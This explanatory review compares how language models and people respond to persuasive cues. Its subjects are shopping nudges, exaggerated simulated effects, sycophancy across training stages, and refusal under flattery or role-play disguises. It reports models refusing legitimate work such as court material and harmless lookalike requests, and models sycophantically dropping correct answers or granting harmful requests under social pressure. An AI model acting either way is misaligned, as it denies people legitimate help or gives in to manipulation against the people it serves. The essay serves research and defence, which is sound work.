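*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, a follow-up by Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), lets readers compare persuasive cues with ordinary product information. Seventeen models and 30 people chose between pairs of products with similar prices and customer ratings in an online shop. In some trials, one product page carried an extra line, such as an expert recommendation, a claim that the product was a best seller or a warning that the offer would end in an hour.

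The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that a shopper chose the product.

| Feature | People | Median of 17 models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher customer rating | 5.0 | 48.8 | 2.9 to 81.2 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.2 | −0.9 to 34.3 |
| Persuasive line or other nudge | 9.9 | 8.8 | −4.0 to 37.2 |

Averaged across features, the models were more susceptible than people, but Cherep and colleagues' statement that the models' biases "exceed human susceptibility across all measured dimensions" is not true of the nudges considered separately. Nine of the seventeen models responded to the nudges less than people did. The median model responded almost ten times as strongly as people to ratings, but slightly less strongly than people to nudges.

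People responded about twice as much to nudges as to ratings, while the median model responded less than a fifth as much to nudges as to ratings. Low variation alone can't explain this difference, because it should have enlarged both responses. The human figures come from only 30 people, and the effect of ratings on them could be due to chance. But even if the true human effect of ratings were 20 points, people would still have given nudges more weight relative to ratings than the median model did.

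A strong response to ratings can hide a strong response to nudges. When Cherep and colleagues gave both products the same rating and price, the nudges' effect rose from 7.7 points to 48.4 on o3 and from 13.4 to 53.3 on GPT-5. These models seem to decide by rating or price first and use other cues to break ties. People might also rely on an expert's recommendation in a tie, but nobody ran that version on them, so the largest nudge effects in the study can't be compared with human results.

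The nudges also included offers with real value, such as free shipping and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which had the second-largest effect. The largest effect came from the claim that Wirecutter, a product review site, had made the product its top pick. Choosing a recommended product over an otherwise equal one is sensible if the recommendation is genuine.

In a further test on six models, telling the agent that the user distrusted expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the nudges, while telling it that the user valued such recommendations made it follow the nudge almost every time. At least in shopping, how much an agent responds to expert advice depends heavily on what it has been told about the user's preferences.

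### Exaggeration without influence

Models also exaggerate effects in psychology experiments on many other subjects. In *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments* (2025), Cui, Li and Zhou had GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 take the place of participants in 156 published experiments. In a typical experiment, participants read about a situation, with one detail changed for some of them, and say how they would judge it or respond.

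According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. All three produced larger effects than the original participants did. Where the original experiment found no significant effect, the models produced one 68% to 83% of the time. They were worse at reproducing interactions, in which the effect of one change depends on another. Hoq and Weninger report that the models replicated 46% to 63% of these.

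Ning Li, who led the project, attributes the larger effects to repeated runs having no distractions and little individual variety. Low variation could also explain many of the significant results in experiments that originally found no significant effect. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) describes an experiment that ran each prompt 190 times and counted every run as a separate participant. All of the interactions were statistically significant, but each explained very little of the variation in the answers. This pattern is typical of pseudoreplication.

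A model can exaggerate human judgments even in a task about word meaning that involves no persuasion. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), people and a model rated ability after reading sentences containing "only" or "even". The model reproduced the direction of the human judgments, but at a temperature of 1.0 it gave the maximum rating every time in the "only" condition.

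Predictions of survey experiments give a rough idea of the size of the exaggeration. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from 51 American survey experiments. (These comparisons are unrelated to the 156 experiments that Cui, Li and Zhou repeated.) GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones (r = .81), but their squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting no effect every time. After rescaling, it was 66% lower. These figures are consistent with predictions about twice as large as the real effects.

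A simulation can appear accurate when the human effects are small. In the same reanalysis, GPT-4's prediction was statistically equivalent to the human effect, within 0.2 standard deviations, in 58 of the 156 comparisons. Many of the human effects were so small that predicting zero every time would have passed the same test in 72.

If models doubled every effect, researchers could still use them to rank interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes proposals to use simulations in this way, but warns that the rankings are less precise than they look. The shopping results suggest that the rankings could also be wrong, because models exaggerated the effect of ratings much more than the effect of price and didn't exaggerate the effect of the typical nudge.

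### Where models respond less than people

Low variation in a model's answers can also make an effect disappear. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes a "correct-answer effect", in which most of a model's answers fall into one category. If a model gives the same answer with and without the experimental change, the measured effect is zero, even if the change strongly affects people.

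This may partly explain why other replications have been less successful than Cui, Li and Zhou's. In a pilot, Wong and Maier compared model results with those of Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology experiments on people. They counted a match only when the model and human results agreed in both direction and statistical significance. Models without personas matched the human results in 7.7% of the selected studies, and adding personas raised this to 37.5%.

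Recent models can also underreact to information about other people's views. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two climate experiments. One used a form of social proof, telling Americans that 79% of their fellow citizens think people should try to fight global warming. The message shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, compared with 0.065 in the model's answers. The tests found no sign that the model overestimated average effects, and ruled out overestimates larger than 0.08 standard deviations.

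That result is evidence against a general rule that models overreact to social proof, but Claude was predicting what someone else would say. A model could be bad at predicting how a norm affects a stranger and still be easily swayed when a user tells it what other people do. Claude also recognised the American experiment in all 20 checks.

A model can predict people's answers well and still misjudge how much a message changes them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models from 2024 and 2025 imitate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data, but their estimates of the messages' effects were wrong by about nine percentage points on average, compared with just over four for the regressions.

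The errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed or supported. Belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at only .11 in the human data, but at .39 in one model's answers. Door-in-the-face affects what people do less than what they promise, so a model that links words and actions too closely could be particularly misleading about such tactics.

Knowing about an experiment doesn't ensure that a model will reproduce its results. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 tasks based on classic social experiments. The best score was 0.847 when models only had to say which way an intervention would change behaviour, but 0.453 when they played the participants and interacted with one another. Reading about Cialdini's experiments may therefore help a model predict their results without making it act like the people in them.

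### What a gap on a compliance tactic has to exceed

When a compliance tactic affects a model more than it affects people, the difference is evidence of unusual sensitivity to social pressure only if it exceeds the same model's exaggeration of other kinds of effects. Nobody has measured that exaggeration for requests that models sometimes refuse. The best available starting point is the factor of about two by which GPT-4 exaggerated effects when predicting survey responses, but predicting how others will respond is a different task from deciding whether to grant a request.

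On the scale of log odds ratios, foot-in-the-door was about two and a half times as strong on the three models that Meincke and colleagues tested in 2026 as the human average, only slightly more than the factor of two. The average effect in 2026 was about the same size as the human averages, so there is no overall gap to explain. GPT-4o mini's response in 2025 was about 2.4 to 4.3 times the human average, depending on which meta-analysis provides the human figure. That model might therefore be somewhat more sensitive to influence than people, but by much less than the raw comparison suggests.

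Jordan found that door-in-the-face lowered compliance in three models. If the tactic raises people's compliance on the same questions, a general tendency to exaggerate human responses can't explain these drops, because exaggeration would produce a larger increase.

The imbalance between foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face on GPT-5 mini is less certain evidence, even though low variation can't explain it. In the shopping experiment, the exaggeration differed between ratings and price, neither of which involves a request from another person. The imbalance between the two tactics could likewise come from how the model weighs different kinds of text, with no special role for social pressure.

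To show that models defer especially to experts, an experimenter would therefore need to compare an expert's endorsement with several non-social changes, such as halving the work requested. A single comparison wouldn't show how much the exaggeration varies among non-social changes.

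## What the gap shows about how safety training generalizes

Developers use examples to train a model to refuse, but examples can't cover every way of asking. They rely on the model to refuse the same request when it comes with a compliment or from someone claiming to be a relative. If these tactics increase compliance, refusal has only partly generalized, but the increase doesn't show why. Experiments on models at different stages of training suggest that models first learn to respond to social cues from human text, and that later training changes this response in ways that vary by developer.

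### Four explanations and what they predict

A social cue might make a model more likely to comply for any of these reasons:

- Human text: models picked up the response from human writing. They should then respond to social cues before any later training, and in the same direction whichever company made them.
- Human approval: training on raters' preferences taught models to go along with the user. The response should then appear, or grow sharply, during that training.
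- Narrow refusals: models learn to refuse plain requests, and the refusals carry over poorly to the same request in a social setting. Training on requests with social cues should then restore most of the refusals.
- Fair evidence: the cue makes it more likely that the request is legitimate. Cues that carry no such information should then have little effect, and the model should judge the request to be less harmful.

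In the 2026 experiment by Meincke and colleagues, every persuasion principle raised compliance on models from three companies. Training on human text would explain this, because the companies use much of the same writing, but so would training on human approval, which is standard across the industry. The agreement between models mainly rules out the possibility that the effect comes from one company's methods.

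The reversal of door-in-the-face is more informative. Jordan found that asking for too much first raised compliance on four Anthropic models and lowered it on three others, one from each company. If models only copied a pattern in human writing, they should all have moved the same way. Training for human approval doesn't predict the falls either, since a model that goes along with the user would say yes more often. The falls could be a reasonable response to evidence, because someone who has just made an outrageous demand is a little less trustworthy, but that can't explain the rises. The difference most likely comes from post-training (everything a developer does after pretraining), which probably varies more between models than the pretraining text does.

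The lift also shrank from 39 points on GPT-4o mini to 16 on three newer models. The newer models learned from much the same kinds of writing, so human text alone gives no reason to expect a large drop. Changes in post-training could explain the drop, but the two experiments also used different requests.

Jordan's rewriting experiment counts against a crude version of the narrow-refusal explanation, in which models refuse by topic. When refused requests for usable material were rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, models always answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests. Their refusals evidently depend on what the user would get, but the experiment doesn't show whether a refusal holds when the content stays the same and only the social setting changes.

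### Models before and after post-training

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of where the response comes from. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to 13 openly available models from five families, at stages from base model to final release. In some prompts, a sentence before the question claimed that one of the options was right. The prompts attributed this claim to various sources, including the user, a professor, and a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The researchers measured how much each claim raised the odds of the option it named.

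Every base model already gave more weight to the professor than to the unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons of this kind in each model family on four sets of questions. The direction was the same in the base and final models in 196 of 200 cases. This is strong evidence that models learn whom to believe from text.

One control sentence mentioned an option without saying that anyone favoured it, and it still had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. Comparing an expert's claim with no sentence would therefore overstate the expert's influence, because the effect comes largely from putting the option's letter in the prompt.

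Post-training seemed to make three of the five model families more deferential. In the base models, the professor's claim raised the odds of the named option about 2.7 times as much as a bare mention did. In the final versions of those three families, it raised them between 7 and 55 times as much.

But post-training also increased the lead of a model's top answer over its second by a factor of 2 to 20 on the same logarithmic scale. In the threshold model, less noise increases both this lead and the effect of a cue, even if sensitivity to the cue stays the same. Much of the apparent growth in deference could therefore come from answers becoming less random.

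Post-training did add one new behaviour, which was dropping correct answers when the user said they didn't seem right but gave no reason or alternative. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers. The final models dropped more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Such an objection contains almost no evidence, so dropping the answer looks like a learned habit of going along with the user.

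Models learn this habit from more than human approval. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training then weakened it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every training stage.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, also found a limited role for preference training. They applied three tests of sycophancy to each training stage of three open model families. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

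In Yang and colleagues' study, base models abandoned correct answers at rates of 59% to 78%, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated from a simple claim to a justification and a citation, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. Base models seem to give way when a user makes a claim or gives reasons, but not when the user only expresses displeasure.

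Human approval may still matter indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that other models, already trained on human preferences, wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data. A model can therefore pick up the effects of approval by imitation. As expected, the preferred answers in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three families.

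Preference training had a much larger effect on one bigger model. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how much a user's stated view shifted a model's answers. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this shift grew from 19 to 42 points during preference training. The largest model Yang and colleagues tested had 8 billion parameters, so their conclusion may not hold for the models most people use.

The same study tested 106 models with leading questions that end in "right?". Recent models from the leading companies resisted the pressure to agree, but none of the four open training recipes produced this resistance at any stage. The leading companies may therefore use a training step that the open recipes lack, though outsiders can't tell what it is. Such a step would also help explain why the Wharton group found smaller lifts on newer models.

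Internal measurements also suggest that post-training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The heads that carry a user's stated opinion already worked in the base model. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). This exaggerates the growth, because those heads were chosen for their strength in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, the effect grew by about a third.

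### Refusing under social pressure

None of the experiments on training stages measured refusals. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) measured them in three sizes of Qwen3.5, using 296 harmful requests. The models received each request both on its own and with a short added passage that used praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to urge them to comply.

After training on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones, the smallest model's refusal rate for requests with the added passage fell by 7.8 percentage points, the middle model's by 25.3 and the largest model's by 27.7. The published gains and losses imply that the largest model refused about 92% of these requests before the training and 64% after it. It still refused about 81% of the plain requests after the training, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the model safer than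 it was.

Wang and colleagues also tried to stop the models from learning the sycophancy. While training them on the same answers, they artificially activated an internal feature associated with sycophancy, so that the models would learn less of the behaviour themselves. They stopped activating the feature before testing. In the largest model, the procedure raised refusals under pressure by 26.4 points, reversing about 95% of the drop caused by the sycophancy training, but raised refusals of plain requests by only about 5 points. In the smallest model, one version of the procedure cut sycophancy by 43 points and refusals of plain requests by 7.

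Refusing a plain request and refusing under social pressure therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, as the narrow-refusal explanation requires. The experiment also supports the idea that learned agreeableness weakens refusals, whether models learn it from human approval or from imitation. However, the researchers' examples of sycophancy included giving in to harmful requests, so the training may have taught some harmful compliance directly. The added passages also instructed the model to comply and had no neutral counterpart of the same length, so they don't isolate a social cue as well as the Wharton prompt pairs do.

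Developers can also use the gap to train models. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, collected harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when they were embedded in other text, such as a role-play. They trained the model to respond to the longer prompt as it had to the plain one. On one test, the share of disguised harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

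The refusals in the training data were Gemini 2.5 Flash's own, so the model could already refuse these requests but had failed to do so in a new setting, the role-play. This is the best evidence for the narrow-refusal explanation. It doesn't show that a compliment or a famous name works the same way, since a role-play changes much more of the prompt.

It is less clear whether such training protects against tactics it leaves out. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar disguises. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tested on new harmful requests but disguised them in the same format as in training. A cleaner experiment would train a model to ignore six of Cialdini's seven principles and measure how much the seventh still increases compliance.

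Refusal training can transfer badly even to plain requests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5 27B fine-tuned to give psychologically informed refusals. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests like those in its training, but it refused only 17.0% of 200 unsafe requests from another test set, down from 59.0% before the fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, persuasion swayed the model more than any of the other three kinds of rewording in the study.

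### Recognising harm without refusing

If the fair-evidence explanation is right, a cue that suggests a request is legitimate should lead the model to represent the request internally as less harmful, whereas the narrow-refusal explanation predicts that the model will still represent it as harmful but comply because refusal didn't carry over.

Researchers can now measure a model's harm and refusal signals separately. An early paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), showed that adding one pattern of internal activity could make a model refuse harmless requests. In *HARC* (2026), Chua, Wu and colleagues measured this refusal signal alongside a signal for harm, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They derived both from the difference in average activity between 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, reading the harm signal at the end of the user's request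 and the refusal signal just before the reply. The two were nearly independent in the later layers of the network, so a model can register harm without moving towards a refusal.

Chua and colleagues then examined three kinds of attack that had succeeded. One left the harm signal high and suppressed the refusal signal, as the narrow-refusal explanation predicts. The other two lowered the harm signal, as the fair-evidence explanation predicts, but it at least partly returned while the model was writing the harmful answer. In those cases the model had misread the request at first, rather than having a good reason to think it legitimate.

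The researchers then trained the models to activate the harm-recognition and refusal signals together. This cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in both models, and the trained models also refused fewer harmless requests. The improvement suggests that a weak link between recognising harm and refusing was a large part of the problem. However, these attacks were much more elaborate than a compliance tactic. Measuring both signals on an open model with the Wharton prompt pairs would show whether a famous name makes a request seem less harmful to the model or only makes the model less likely to refuse.

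### When a model names the tactic

Flattery raised average compliance among the models that Meincke and colleagues tested in 2026, even though some of the models identified the flattery in their reasoning. The group concludes that the models' susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning.

We can't tell from the averages whether noticing a tactic protects a model from it. The liking prompt raised compliance from 19% to 26%. If the models had noticed the flattery in a fifth of conversations and refused every time, they would have had to comply in 32.5% of the others to reach 26% overall. Noticing could therefore be a complete defence even though the prompt raised compliance on average. To settle this, we would need published figures for how often the models named a tactic and how often they complied when they did.

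*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) classified 500 pieces of reasoning from cases where a model followed a misleading cue, either an authority's view or a majority's. In about 35% of the cases involving factual questions, the reasoning reached the correct answer, but the model then gave the one the cue suggested. The cue's influence bypassed the written reasoning in those cases. On moral questions, the cue had entered the reasoning in about 82% of cases, so the reasoning reached no sound conclusion for the final answer to contradict. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often reasoning prevents them.

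Two earlier studies found opposite effects of reasoning. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), models resisted persuasion much better with reasoning on than off. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), models trained to reason about harmless mathematics or code sometimes used their reasoning to justify granting harmful requests, for example by imagining a benefit or a legal exception. A small amount of training in reasoning about safety largely corrected this. Reasoning probably helps most when a model has learned to use it to question the request.

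People often fail to notice persuasion too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to steer people towards particular products. Only 22.3% reported noticing any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot was told to hide its intent. People also largely kept their choices after the researchers revealed how the persuasion worked. Recognising a tactic before deciding may have more effect than learning about it afterwards. Jordan cites research in which negotiators who detected door-in-the-face trusted the other side less.

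These figures can't show whether models notice more often than people. The experimenters asked people about bias, while the models mentioned flattery unprompted, and asking probably produces more reports than waiting for spontaneous comments. People thinking aloud during a request would be a fairer comparison.

### Ignoring cues and using context

A model that ignored everything except the bare request would be immune to compliance tactics, but it would also ignore good reasons to help. Irpan and colleagues tested for this problem on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful. The table compares no extra training with two kinds of consistency training. One trains the model to give the same reply with and without the text around the request, and the other trains it to keep its internal activity the same.

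| Model | Extra training | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same reply | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same internal activity | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Same reply | 11.0% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
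| Gemma 3 27B | Same internal activity | 56.3% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

Training for the same reply gave much better protection, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, which surrounds them with the kind of text attackers use. Each set of harmless requests has only about a hundred items, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the rise in refusals on WildJailbreak is too large for chance to explain.

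The drop probably comes from the choice of training examples. For this task, every example was a request that the model should refuse, so the model could succeed by refusing anything with suspicious text around it. A model that had learned to disregard such text would answer the harmless requests as often as before. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples, as developers usually do, would reduce the problem. The drop also varies by model and was much smaller for Gemma 3 27B.

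Some models already treat legitimate context as a warning sign. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on material from criminal cases. The models refused more often when told that the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court, although courts have to deal with such material. Paraphrases of the same length and style also led to more refusals than giving no explanation. The size of the effect depended on the wording, as it does for compliance tactics. Apertus, an open model, refused 34 of 200 requests with one version of the lawyer's explanation and 57 with the other.

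This is a problem for the fair-evidence explanation, because a model that weighed evidence sensibly would give a lawyer's stated purpose some credit, or at worst ignore it as unverifiable. The Wharton results are similarly mixed. Models complied more when a famous scientist made the request than when a stranger did, but less than when the request came with no scenario. Models respond to who is asking, but often in ways that don't track whether the request is legitimate.

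*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces excessive refusals to harmless features of the harmful examples in safety training. Words such as "inject" and "execute" can suggest danger in some settings but are routine in database work. A model that learns to refuse partly because of such features will refuse harmless requests that contain them, and it may also answer harmful requests that lack them. Both errors could therefore have the same cause. Training on harmless requests that contained these features reduced the excessive refusals.

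Prompt instructions have a related weakness. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, instructing models to resist outside influence made them follow cues less often, but did not make them better at distinguishing correct cues from misleading ones. A model that follows fewer cues of every kind will score better on a test of misleading cues, but worse when the user is right.

The trade-off seems avoidable. Yao and colleagues argue that when someone disagrees with a model, it should keep a firmly held answer if the objection gives no reason, trust credible sources more than discredited ones, and give way less the more confident it was. None of their 13 models did all three, but at least one model managed each. For instance, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 usually kept its firmest answers when the user proposed a different one, while two other model families gave up nearly all of theirs.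 The models that Chua and colleagues trained also resisted attacks better without refusing more harmless requests.

Developers still have to decide which cues a model should ignore, because consistency training can only enforce the decision they make. A model can't check a user's claim to be a pharmacist, for example, so the right response depends on how much harm a false claim could do.

### What a gap leaves out

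Models with similarly small lifts can differ greatly in how often they comply without a tactic. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, used no tactics when they asked models to write persuasive messages on topics such as radicalization. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A tactic might add little in either case, and someone who looked only at lifts would then rate the two kinds of model as equally robust.

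A large lift can likewise come from a model that is undecided. Yao and colleagues found that a claim moved a model's log odds by roughly similar amounts whether or not the model was confident in its answer, so whether the answer changed depended mostly on its initial confidence. A lift of 40 points on borderline requests therefore doesn't mean that the model's firmest refusals are weak. And a model that rarely changes its answer may resist claims in general, including those that would correct its mistakes.

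Opus 5 gave some opinions more often after door-in-the-face. Jordan notes that, under published guidelines, models shouldn't refuse to give opinions of this kind because of their topic, so the original refusals may have been mistakes that the tactic corrected.

A study of compliance tactics should at least report how often the model complies with harmful requests and with harmless lookalikes, each with and without the tactic. If the tactic raises compliance with harmful requests only, it has weakened the model's judgement. If it raises both equally, the model has become more willing in general. If it doesn't raise compliance but the model refuses half of the harmless requests, the model's resistance comes with a large loss of usefulness.

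Even these four rates can't show that safety training caused a gap if the models also differ in other ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a more suitable comparison between two versions of a model with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. OpenAI trained one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. Running the Wharton prompt pairs on two such models would show whether the way a model learns safety changes how much a social cue affects its responses.
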